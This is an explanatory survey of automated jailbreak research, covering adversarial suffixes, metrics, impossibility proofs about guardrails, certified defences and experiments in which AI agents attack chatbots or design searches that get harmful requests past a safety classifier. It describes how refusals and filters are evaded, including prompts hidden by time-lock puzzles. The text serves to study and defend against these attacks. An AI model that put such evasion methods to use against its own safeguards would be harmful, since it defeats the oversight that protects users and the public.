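# Automated search for jailbreak suffixes, and whether models can be hardened without losing capability

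## Refusal training, adversarial suffixes and what a patch would mean

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help that its developer trained or set it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories, role-plays or disguised questions that a person could easily think up. Others are adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text, often meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The model then complies with a request it would otherwise have refused. Since 2023 researchers have found such strings by automated search, in which a program or an AI system proposes candidates, tests them and keeps what works. Developers therefore need to know how easily and in what quantity a machine can find these strings, and whether refusals can withstand them without the model becoming less able, or less willing, to do harmless work.

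Language models work on tokens. Software cuts the text into short pieces (a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark), and each piece has a number in a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. An answer of $H$ tokens therefore has the probability

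$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

The developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the answer so far are all part of this one sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

Developers first train a model on a large amount of internet text, some of it objectionable, and then teach it to decline harmful requests. In the usual method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the main model more likely to give answers that score well. If $R(x)$ is the total probability of all answers to the input $x$ that decline to help, refusal training pushes $R(x)$ close to 1 for the harmful requests in the training data. The developer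 relies on the model to generalise to requests that are worded differently. The model does not check requests against a written rule, and it mostly retains what it learned about the forbidden subjects.

An adversarial suffix $s$ exploits that reliance: $R(x)$ is near 1 for the request alone, but $R(xs)$ is low once the suffix is added. A universal jailbreak has this effect on most harmful requests in a domain, using the same trick each time. Refusal is brittle partly because it depends heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. A change of style can also be enough to get past it. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes how researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse, and likens the guardrails of many systems to suggestions. Because most systems sample their answers, a prompt that fails once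 may also work when it is sent again.

### The question of July 2023

Until the middle of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and several attempts to generate them automatically had given poor results. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then reported a search that worked reliably on small open models and produced suffixes that also worked on commercial ones. A single suffix got Vicuna-7B to give harmful answers to 98% of 100 new test requests, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to 84%. The team then tested suffixes from open models on five commercial systems, whose weights they did not have, using 388 harmful requests.

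| Target model | Harmful answers to the plain request | Harmful answers when at least one of several suffixes worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere in the same paper, the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 87.9% and 53.6%. Zou and colleagues were wary of reading the low figure for Claude 2 as a sign that better training was already closing the gap. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it was a good stand-in for OpenAI's models but a worse one for Anthropic's, and a content filter in Claude's chat interface may have stopped some attempts. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Matt Fredrikson, a co-author of the paper, said that people can attack a very large closed model by studying small, free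 ones, and that his team had no convincing way to stop it.

Zou and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether adversarial training would work, a question that has occupied the field since. This was the obvious remedy: attack the model during training, teach it the right response to each successful attack, and repeat. They asked whether the resulting models would resist such attacks, including slightly stronger versions, and "prove robust while maintaining their high generative capabilities". They noted in passing that for classical machine-learning models the answer was decidedly no. They also asked whether more of the ordinary alignment training might partly solve the problem, and whether something in pre-training could prevent it.

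Their pessimism came from computer vision, where tiny changes to a picture had been fooling classifiers for a decade. Hardly anyone deployed the best defences, because they took too much computing, lowered accuracy on normal pictures, and usually held only against a narrowly defined attack. Two years later NIST still described making such classifiers both robust and accurate as an open problem. The precedent is suggestive, though a language model under attack only has to decline, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly.

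Both attacks and defences have changed since 2023. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes and an already public attack to break one model, but over seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had so far broken every model it tried. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in two frontier models and, with the same attacks, none in two others (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

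### Three things called a patch

In ordinary software, a patch removes a fault, so users who install it no longer need to worry about that fault. Zou and colleagues wrote on the web page for their 2023 paper that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched". Whether they were right depends largely on what a patch is supposed to do.

A developer can easily block a known string, either with a filter that looks for the exact text or with a round of training that teaches the model to refuse when it appears. This takes few resources and rarely blocks a harmless request, because ordinary users don't type meaningless strings by accident. Zou and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected some of the exact strings to stop working. They also pointed out that an automated method can produce a virtually unlimited supply of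 new ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, so even if only a tiny fraction of them work, there are too many to list.

Hardening is meant to defeat the search for attacks, including attacks nobody has yet seen. The developer changes the model or puts a safety classifier beside it. Anthropic describes the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 as AI systems that accompany the model and detect and block dangerous uses. Hardening is a matter of degree. If a new search finds nothing within its budget, the defence has held up to that budget, so the useful measure is the time, number of queries or money an attack takes. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks, which a model with a long blocklist could also pass. Testing for hardening therefore requires an adaptive test, in which the attacker develops the attack against the defence in question.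 The history of image classifiers shows why adaptive tests are needed. NIST recounts how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and how another team circumvented thirteen defences.

The third aim is to limit the damage when a string does work. Kumari, in *Explained*, a 2026 article for Business Standard, reports Microsoft's advice to assume that somebody will manipulate the model, restrict the data and tools it can reach, require human approval for sensitive steps and monitor what it does. The same jailbreak may produce offensive text from a chatbot but let an attacker steal a database through an agent, a model that acts through software tools. Developers have begun to grade jailbreaks accordingly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help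 with cyberattacks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, in Tom's Hardware, the scale gives zero to three points each for the capability gained, its breadth, the ease of using the jailbreak and the ease of discovering it. A jailbreak that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero for capability gained, however well it defeats the model's refusal.

An agent can still do damage when its final answer is filtered. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on two small models in an agent framework and found that a system could suppress the unsafe final answer while its planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe.

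The question Zou raised in 2023 is about hardening. A developer who announces that a jailbreak "no longer works" may have done any of the three, and readers can't tell which from the announcement alone.

### What the attacker holds and what the attacker sees

How much a defence has to withstand depends on the attacker's access. Attackers are most powerful when they have the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. Security researchers call this white-box access. It lets attackers calculate how a change in the input shifts the model's probabilities, while others must guess from its replies. It also makes suffixes almost unnecessary, because someone who can alter the weights can train the refusals away. Davies reported much less progress in safeguards for open-weight models than for closed ones. This is unsurprising, because a classifier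 that runs on the developer's servers can't protect a copy running on someone else's machine.

Users of a commercial service normally have black-box access, meaning that they can send requests and read the responses. Some services also return token probabilities or let the user adjust how the model samples its answers, while others return only text. A system that shows only whether an attempt was blocked gives the attacker the least information. The attacker learns one yes or no per attempt, pays for each one, and may draw attention to the account by making many. Even that can be enough against weak defences. NIST similarly distinguishes between attackers who see a classifier's confidence scores and those who see only its final label, and reports that recent label-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access, for instance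 when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

Suffixes found on a model the attacker has full access to can transfer to one the attacker can only query. In the 2023 test, the attackers had black-box access to GPT-4 but white-box access to its smaller relatives, which made up for much of what they couldn't see in GPT-4. A claim that a closed model is hard to attack from outside therefore depends on an assumption about how closely any open model resembles it.

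### Four measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If $D$ is the set of requests, $\tau$ the change that the attack makes to each request $P$, $L$ the target model, and $J$ a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{P\in D}J\big(L(\tau(P)),P\big).$$

Each symbol involves a choice by the researchers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates fail because the studies measured different things, as if a drug trial compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The judge may be a human expert, another language model, or a crude program that looks for certain words, and each makes different mistakes. A judge that counts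 any answer without an apology as a success will mistake confident nonsense for dangerous help. The choice of requests also affects the rate, since some topics have far stronger safeguards than others.

An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, so the same attack on the same model could be reported as 5% or 92% successful. In the founding paper, Zou and colleagues checked eight sampled answers per prompt for PaLM-2 and counted a success if any was harmful, but they set the GPT and Claude models to give a fixed answer. We therefore can't tell from the reported rates of 66.0% for PaLM-2 and 46.9% for GPT-4 which model was more vulnerable.

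A rate measured under attack also needs a baseline. Mia and colleagues recommend crediting a defence only with its improvement on the model's own refusal rate. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons uses a related measure, the Resilience Gap, which is how far a system's safety score drops under jailbreak attack. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack.

The other three measures concern the drawbacks of a defence. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks. Capability loss is the drop in quality or accuracy on harmless tasks, which a tester measures by giving the same tasks to the model with and without the defence. Computing overhead covers the extra training, which the developer does once, and the extra computation and delay on every request. Some defences run the model several times per question or have a second model read each exchange,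 and in an agent that takes dozens of steps, this overhead can recur at each step.

None of these figures means much alone, as a few invented systems show.

| Invented system | Attack success rate | False refusal rate | Capability cost | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 0% | 100% | Total | Below zero, since refusals are short |
| Answers every request | Near 100% | 0% | None | None |
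| Ordinary model with a block on one published string | 0% on that string, unchanged on new ones | Unchanged | None | Negligible |

A system that refuses every request is perfectly secure and cheap to run, but nobody would use it. It still beats every real model if attack success rate is the only measure. The blocklist looks flawless in all four columns when the tester tries only the published suffix.

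A model can also refuse harmless questions without scoring lower on capability tests. If it declined every question that named a pathogen, it would do as well as before on a mathematics exam but be useless to a microbiologist. To detect this, testers need to ask harmless questions that closely resemble the forbidden ones.

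## What can be proved about blocking every attack

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the proof holds, no amount of training or filtering could fully harden a model. The proof, by NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026). It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The trade press accepted the result without question, as in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

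### Vassilev's theorem and the model that refuses everything

Vassilev considers an organisation with a policy $\Pi$ on what its AI system may be asked, and writes $\Gamma_\Pi$ for the set of prompts that the policy blocks as unacceptable. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He represents every kind of guardrail as a "checker" $C$, a program that takes a statement $T$ and a proposed proof $p$ and returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ proves it. His theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement $T$ such that $C(T,p)\neq 1$ for every $p$.

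For the unprovable truth, Vassilev takes a blocked prompt $x$ and a number $n$ and uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length $>n$", which means that $x$ has too little pattern for any program of $n$ bits or fewer to print it. There are only finitely many such short programs and infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify one of these truths for a very large $n$, a program could go through all blocked prompts and all proofs, stop at the first verified case and print that $x$. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down $n$, which is far less than $n$ bits when $n is large. It would then print a string that no program of its length can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify any of these truths once $n$ is large enough.

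Gregory Chaitin published this argument in 1974. The truth that the checker can't verify is about how far $x$ can be compressed, not whether $x$ is forbidden or gets past the guardrail. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow. A model that refuses every request is a counterexample. Its set of blocked prompts contains every string, so the set is infinite and the proof still applies, and there are still truths about compression that its checker can't verify. Yet no prompt jailbreaks it. Vassilev's definition of alignment would exclude this model, because the definition requires the system to process acceptable prompts as well as block undesirable ones, but his proof never uses that requirement.

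Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. This version has the same gap and another one. The proof has two cases, and in one of them the chosen statement about $x$ is false. Vassilev treats the checker's failure to prove that statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove.

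### When a perfect guard exists

A better-founded impossibility result must also require that harmless material gets through. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, do this for guards that inspect a model's outputs. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Assuming the model can produce any finite string, they prove that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given string is forbidden.

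An algorithm that decides whether a string is forbidden can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden. We can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces $w$, then check whether the guard blocks it. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not. For example, a program might carry out a long calculation and then delete the user's files if the calculation ever ends. To classify it correctly, the guard must determine whether the calculation ends, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. For a policy of this kind, Amer and colleagues show that every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and that every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted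 ones. A model that refuses everything is sound, for instance, but it withholds every harmless answer. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a guardrail between an AI agent and the computer it controls. It also includes a short proof that no finite blacklist can stop every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many of them.

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still make them very rarely in use. Amer and colleagues note that a model with a cap on answer length has only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard for it exists, at least as an impossibly large table. They also show that, even without a cap, average error can be as low as one likes. Some finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9999% of what the model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks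 everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. The proof shows only that such a guard exists; for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can build one for every such set.

A low average error is no protection by itself, because an attacker doesn't pick outputs at random from ordinary use. If attacks make up a share $\alpha$ of uses and succeed with probability $\sigma$, and each success does at least $\lambda$ damage, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. If, hypothetically, $\alpha$ were one in 10,000 and $\sigma$ were 1%, a service with 100 million uses a day would give 100 harmful answers daily. The theorem doesn't give the value of $\sigma$, which a developer needs to know.

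For agents, a monitor can get around the problem by watching a program run and stopping it just before it takes a forbidden action. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact, provided that somebody has specified the harmful actions and that the monitor sees every action and can stop it. For example, software can exactly enforce the rule "Never delete this database." Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in text that the system gives to a person, or in what a program writes to an ordinary file.

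### Behaviour that training weakens but does not remove

The results so far would apply to any program that produces text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead start from how refusal training changes a language model. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved part $\mathbb{P}_+$:

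$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

Training reduces the weight $\alpha$ but leaves it above zero. A prompt then shifts the weights, because text that is much likelier under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$ is evidence that the ill-behaved part is producing it. After a prompt $s$ of $n$ sentences, the odds between the two parts are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n},$$

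where $\beta$ measures how strongly a typical sentence from the ill-behaved part distinguishes it from the other. The odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so any positive $\alpha$ eventually loses its protective effect. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved part's level, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$.

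The guaranteed attack length grows only logarithmically as bad behaviour becomes rarer, which is bad for defenders. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a length of about one to seven sentences. At $\beta=5$, training that made the bad behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences. Generating $N$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log N/\beta$, so using a thousand times as much computing per request adds about one and a half sentences. A standing instruction to behave well is more effective, because the guaranteed attack length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. The model's own replies in a conversation also make the attack harder.

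Wolf and colleagues checked the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned on statements showing an undesired trait, and fed text sampled from the copy to the original. The original began to show the trait after about three sentences, close to the prediction. The traits were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much easier to bring out than working instructions for something dangerous. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times higher in the chat model than in the version without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

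The theorem applies only if the model's ill-behaved part keeps a fixed positive weight, behaves badly after every possible prompt, and remains distinguishable from the other part however long the text becomes. A model can have some tiny probability of giving harmful answers without meeting these conditions. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful sentence at each step, whatever came before. Long runs of harmful text would then be so improbable that no persistently ill-behaved part could have a fixed weight, and no prompt could raise the risk. The suffix attacks show that current models are not like this, but the theorem doesn't rule out building one that is.

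Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might in theory serve as a guardrail, since attacks on better-aligned models must be longer. However, their formula gives a length at which some attack is guaranteed to exist. Shorter attacks may exist too, so a developer can't use the formula to set a safe limit.

### Filters that use less computing than the model

A developer can put a filter in front of a model instead of changing the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. They require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out refusing everything. They also assume that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't see the model's internal workings.

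The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver has to find

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number $t$ times in succession, and extra computers don't help. If $t$ is within the model's reach but beyond the filter's, the model can read a message that the filter can't.

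A block of encrypted text would look suspicious, so Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary prose. They generate the prose with a language model, using the encrypted message in place of the random numbers that normally determine which tokens the model samples. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter too slow to solve the puzzle can't tell the message from random numbers, or the resulting text from an innocent prompt, so it lets the text through. The target model has enough computing time to recover the message from the text, solve the puzzle and obey the hidden request.

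No ordinary chatbot does this. Ball and colleagues built the target model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography that look artificial have often turned into real attacks, and cite the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case. This precedent is a reason for caution about small filters that use little compute, but it doesn't show that the filter on any existing model has such a hole.

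A filter that reads the answer has an easier task, because harmful instructions in plain language are visible however well the attacker disguised the request. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem on output filters covers cases where harm shows only in the consequences, and in those cases even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. This is less restrictive for a developer who holds the weights, because the theorem on prompt filters doesn't cover a detector that reads the model's internal activity while it processes the prompt.

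### From existence to cost

None of these proofs sets a minimum on the work needed to attack an existing commercial model. Ball and colleagues can produce their attacks with little work, but only against the model they designed. Wolf and colleagues construct their prompts by sampling from the ill-behaved part of the model, which outsiders don't have, though a fine-tuned substitute was enough in their test.

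A jailbreak suffix can exist and still be extremely hard to find. There are roughly $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. If one in a million defeated a given model's refusals, an attacker guessing at random would need about a million tries to find one. If only one in $10^{30}$ did, there would still be $10^{17}$ working suffixes, but finding the first would take around 30 trillion years at a billion guesses a second. An impossibility theorem holds equally for both models. Real attackers do better than random guessing, and only experiments can measure how much better.

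Vassilev's practical advice aims for a state in which, as he puts it in the NIST announcement, "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, and that new rules make their task harder because prompts that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. He recommends having red teams (people hired to attack the system) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, continuously updating the system against whatever they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound even if the theorem doesn't apply to jailbreaks. How expensive a defender must make an attack depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. A jailbreak that costs $10,000 to find is a poor investment for one answer, but it costs only $10 per request if it works on a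 thousand requests before anybody notices.

### A guarantee against short suffixes

Defenders can also prove things, if they narrow the claim. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, devised a defence called erase-and-check, which holds against every suffix up to a chosen length, including suffixes that nobody has found yet. It needs a safety filter $h$ that returns 1 for a text it judges harmful and 0 otherwise. When a prompt $Q$ arrives, the procedure runs the filter on $Q$, then on $Q$ without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If $E_i(Q)$ is the prompt with the last $i$ tokens removed, the verdict is

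$$\text{EC}(Q)=\max_{0\le i\le d} h\big(E_i(Q)\big),$$

so a single flag is enough to block the prompt.

Suppose now that an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and adds a suffix $s$ of $l$ tokens, with $l\le d$. One of the versions checked is the prompt with exactly $l$ tokens removed, which is $P$ itself. Therefore

$$\text{EC}(P+s)\;\ge\; h\big(E_l(P+s)\big)=h(P).$$

If the filter flags the bare request, the procedure flags it with any suffix of at most $d$ tokens. This holds however the attacker found the suffix, however much computing the search used, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under such attacks as the filter catches when the requests are bare, and testers can measure this guaranteed minimum without running any attack.

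Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests from Zou's 2023 study. Llama 2, instructed to act as a judge, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests they had held back from training. When they aimed an automated search at the DistilBERT filter without the erasing step, 12 added tokens were enough to make it pass every harmful request.

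The procedure can also block harmless prompts. With $d=20$ it runs 21 checks per prompt, and a single mistaken flag blocks the prompt. If the filter errs on 0.1% of harmless texts, the procedure may wrongly flag up to $21\times0.1\%=2.1\%$ of harmless requests, or as few as 0.1% if the errors all fall on the same requests. The rate could also be higher than a test on complete requests would suggest, because a shortened request can look more harmful than the original. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill" when the end is missing. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the procedure correctly passed about 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, which they had trained on shortened harmless prompts as well.

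Guarantees that cover more kinds of attack quickly require many more checks. An attacker might put the added text in the middle of the request or scatter single tokens through it, and the procedure must then try every possible removal. The table applies the same 0.1% error rate to a prompt of 100 tokens and assumes that errors on different versions are independent.

| Added text covered by the guarantee | Versions to check | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
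|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2.1% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | About 1.3 billion | Practically all |

In practice, a filter's errors on different versions of the same prompt are far from independent, because the versions resemble each other. When checking for a single attack block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, Kumar and colleagues' DistilBERT filter still passed 118 of 120 harmless prompts (98.3%). Computing time is harder to keep low. When they checked for scattered attack tokens, the average time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasing to 28 seconds for six tokens.

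Checking only some of the versions is faster but loses the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of them detected over 90% of machine-found suffixes in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. However, the search that produced those suffixes targeted only the filter, so this did not test the shortened procedure against an adaptive attack.

Even the full procedure guarantees detection only of requests that the filter would flag on their own, and only if the original wording is still in the prompt. An attacker can escape the guarantee by adding a twenty-first token. Raising $d$ to 200 would cover suffixes of up to 200 tokens, but the false-flag rate on long prompts could rise to 20%. No value of $d$ helps against translation, rewording (such as turning the request into verse) or a request spread over several messages, because removing tokens doesn't bring back the original request.

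## Experiments in which AI systems search for jailbreaks

The proofs don't establish how much work it takes to find a jailbreak that exists. Researchers have tried to measure this by using AI systems in three roles. An attacker model can try to persuade the target model to comply through conversation. A model can be trained to produce candidate strings, after which each new string takes little work. An AI agent can also write and improve a program that searches for the strings.

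### Reasoning models in conversation with their targets

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested the first role with four reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Each attacker received written instructions and a harmful goal, then sent ten messages to each of nine targets without further supervision. Repeating this for 70 harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and weapons, produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages. Three AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance that a layperson could follow.

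The study's overall success rate is 97.14%, which is easy to misread as the chance that an attack works. It means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score at least once, from at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Counting this way can turn modest rates into a very high one. If every pairing had succeeded on only 10% of requests, independently of the others, the overall rate would have been

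$$1-0.9^{36}\approx 97.7\%.$$

The rates for individual targets are more informative, and they differ enormously.

| Target model | Requests with a top-scoring answer to at least one of the four attackers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 | 34.29% |
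| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 | 2.86% |

These figures still pool four attackers. When the results are instead pooled over all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. One attacker's success rate against one target can't exceed the pooled rate of either. DeepSeek-R1 therefore got top-scoring answers from Claude 4 Sonnet on at most two requests, and Qwen3 235B got them from any one target on at most nine. Against DeepSeek-V3, the weakest target, the best single attacker succeeded on between 26% and 90% of requests, and the pooled figures can't narrow that range.

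Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the 70 requests to the targets directly. DeepSeek-V3 again did worst, but only about 4% of its answers got the top score, so the conversations clearly made a difference. Their conclusion that the attacker has to be a reasoning model is less certain. They tried one non-reasoning model as the attacker, on a subset of the requests, and it got four top-scoring replies out of 900. But Qwen3 235B, which is a reasoning model, also did badly, often confusing its role and trying to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. The successful attackers also had human help, because the researchers refined the instructions through extensive pretesting. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't seem to be enough.

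The judges are another source of doubt. They agreed well on roughly how harmful a reply was (an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on the exact score (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the success rate depends on one exact score. But when the three researchers scored 100 replies themselves, their averages were very close to the judges'. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, which is not ideal. More importantly, a detailed answer can be wrong, and Hagendorff and colleagues could check only some of the answers for accuracy.

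The team also tested a simple defence in which the system added a short, fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. The highest score in each conversation averaged 2.6, compared with 4.0 in the main experiment. The team did not adapt the attack to the reminder, and did not determine how much the reminder would reduce the model's helpfulness on harmless requests.

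### Trained generators and AI-written search programs

Conversation is flexible, but the attacker has to start again with each request. A trained generator spreads its cost differently. If a search costs $c$ per string, while a generator costs $F$ to train and $g$ for each string it produces, the generator is cheaper for any number of strings above

$$n=\frac{F}{c-g}.$$

In a hypothetical example where training the generator costs $1,000, each search costs $5 and each generated string costs one cent, the generator becomes cheaper than searching after about 200 strings.

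In *GASP*, Basani and Zhang (2025) trained a generator of adversarial suffixes and tested it with only black-box access to the target models. In the published abstract, they claim a higher success rate, shorter training and faster generation than earlier methods, but give no figures. The abstract is therefore evidence that the approach works, but not of how many strings a given budget would produce.

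GASP's suffixes are also readable. The suffixes of 2023 were mostly gibberish, which a developer can catch with a simple filter that measures how improbable a text is, with little effect on ordinary users. A filter strict enough to catch readable suffixes is more likely to block unusual but harmless prose too, so the defender has to accept more false refusals or find a better way to judge the text's purpose.

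In the third role, the AI system works as a researcher. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 published search methods with their results, and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones without human help. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI that reads a policy and a message and labels the message safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best method from one run got 32 of the 40 past the classifier (80%), and the best from a second, independent run got 30 past it (75%). The best published method got 19 past it (47.5%).

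With only 40 test requests, the success rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for 32 successes and about 33% to 63% for 19. The researchers also reported the version from each run that scored highest on the test requests, which somewhat inflates the result, although they chose the best published method in the same way. Luck is still unlikely to explain the gap, because it is wide and the two runs had similar results.

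An attack counted as successful when the classifier labelled the harmful request safe, so no separate judge was needed. The 80% is therefore the rate at which attacks got past a filter. The experiment didn't measure how often an attacker would have received a harmful answer, because there was no chatbot behind the filter. A real attacker would also need the same text to overcome the chatbot's own refusals.

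Each attack could use up to $3\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A high-end AI chip with a theoretical peak of about $10^{15}$ operations a second would need at least five minutes to perform that many, and over three hours for all 40 requests. Real programs run well below the peak, but the attacks would still take little computing time by the standards of AI research.

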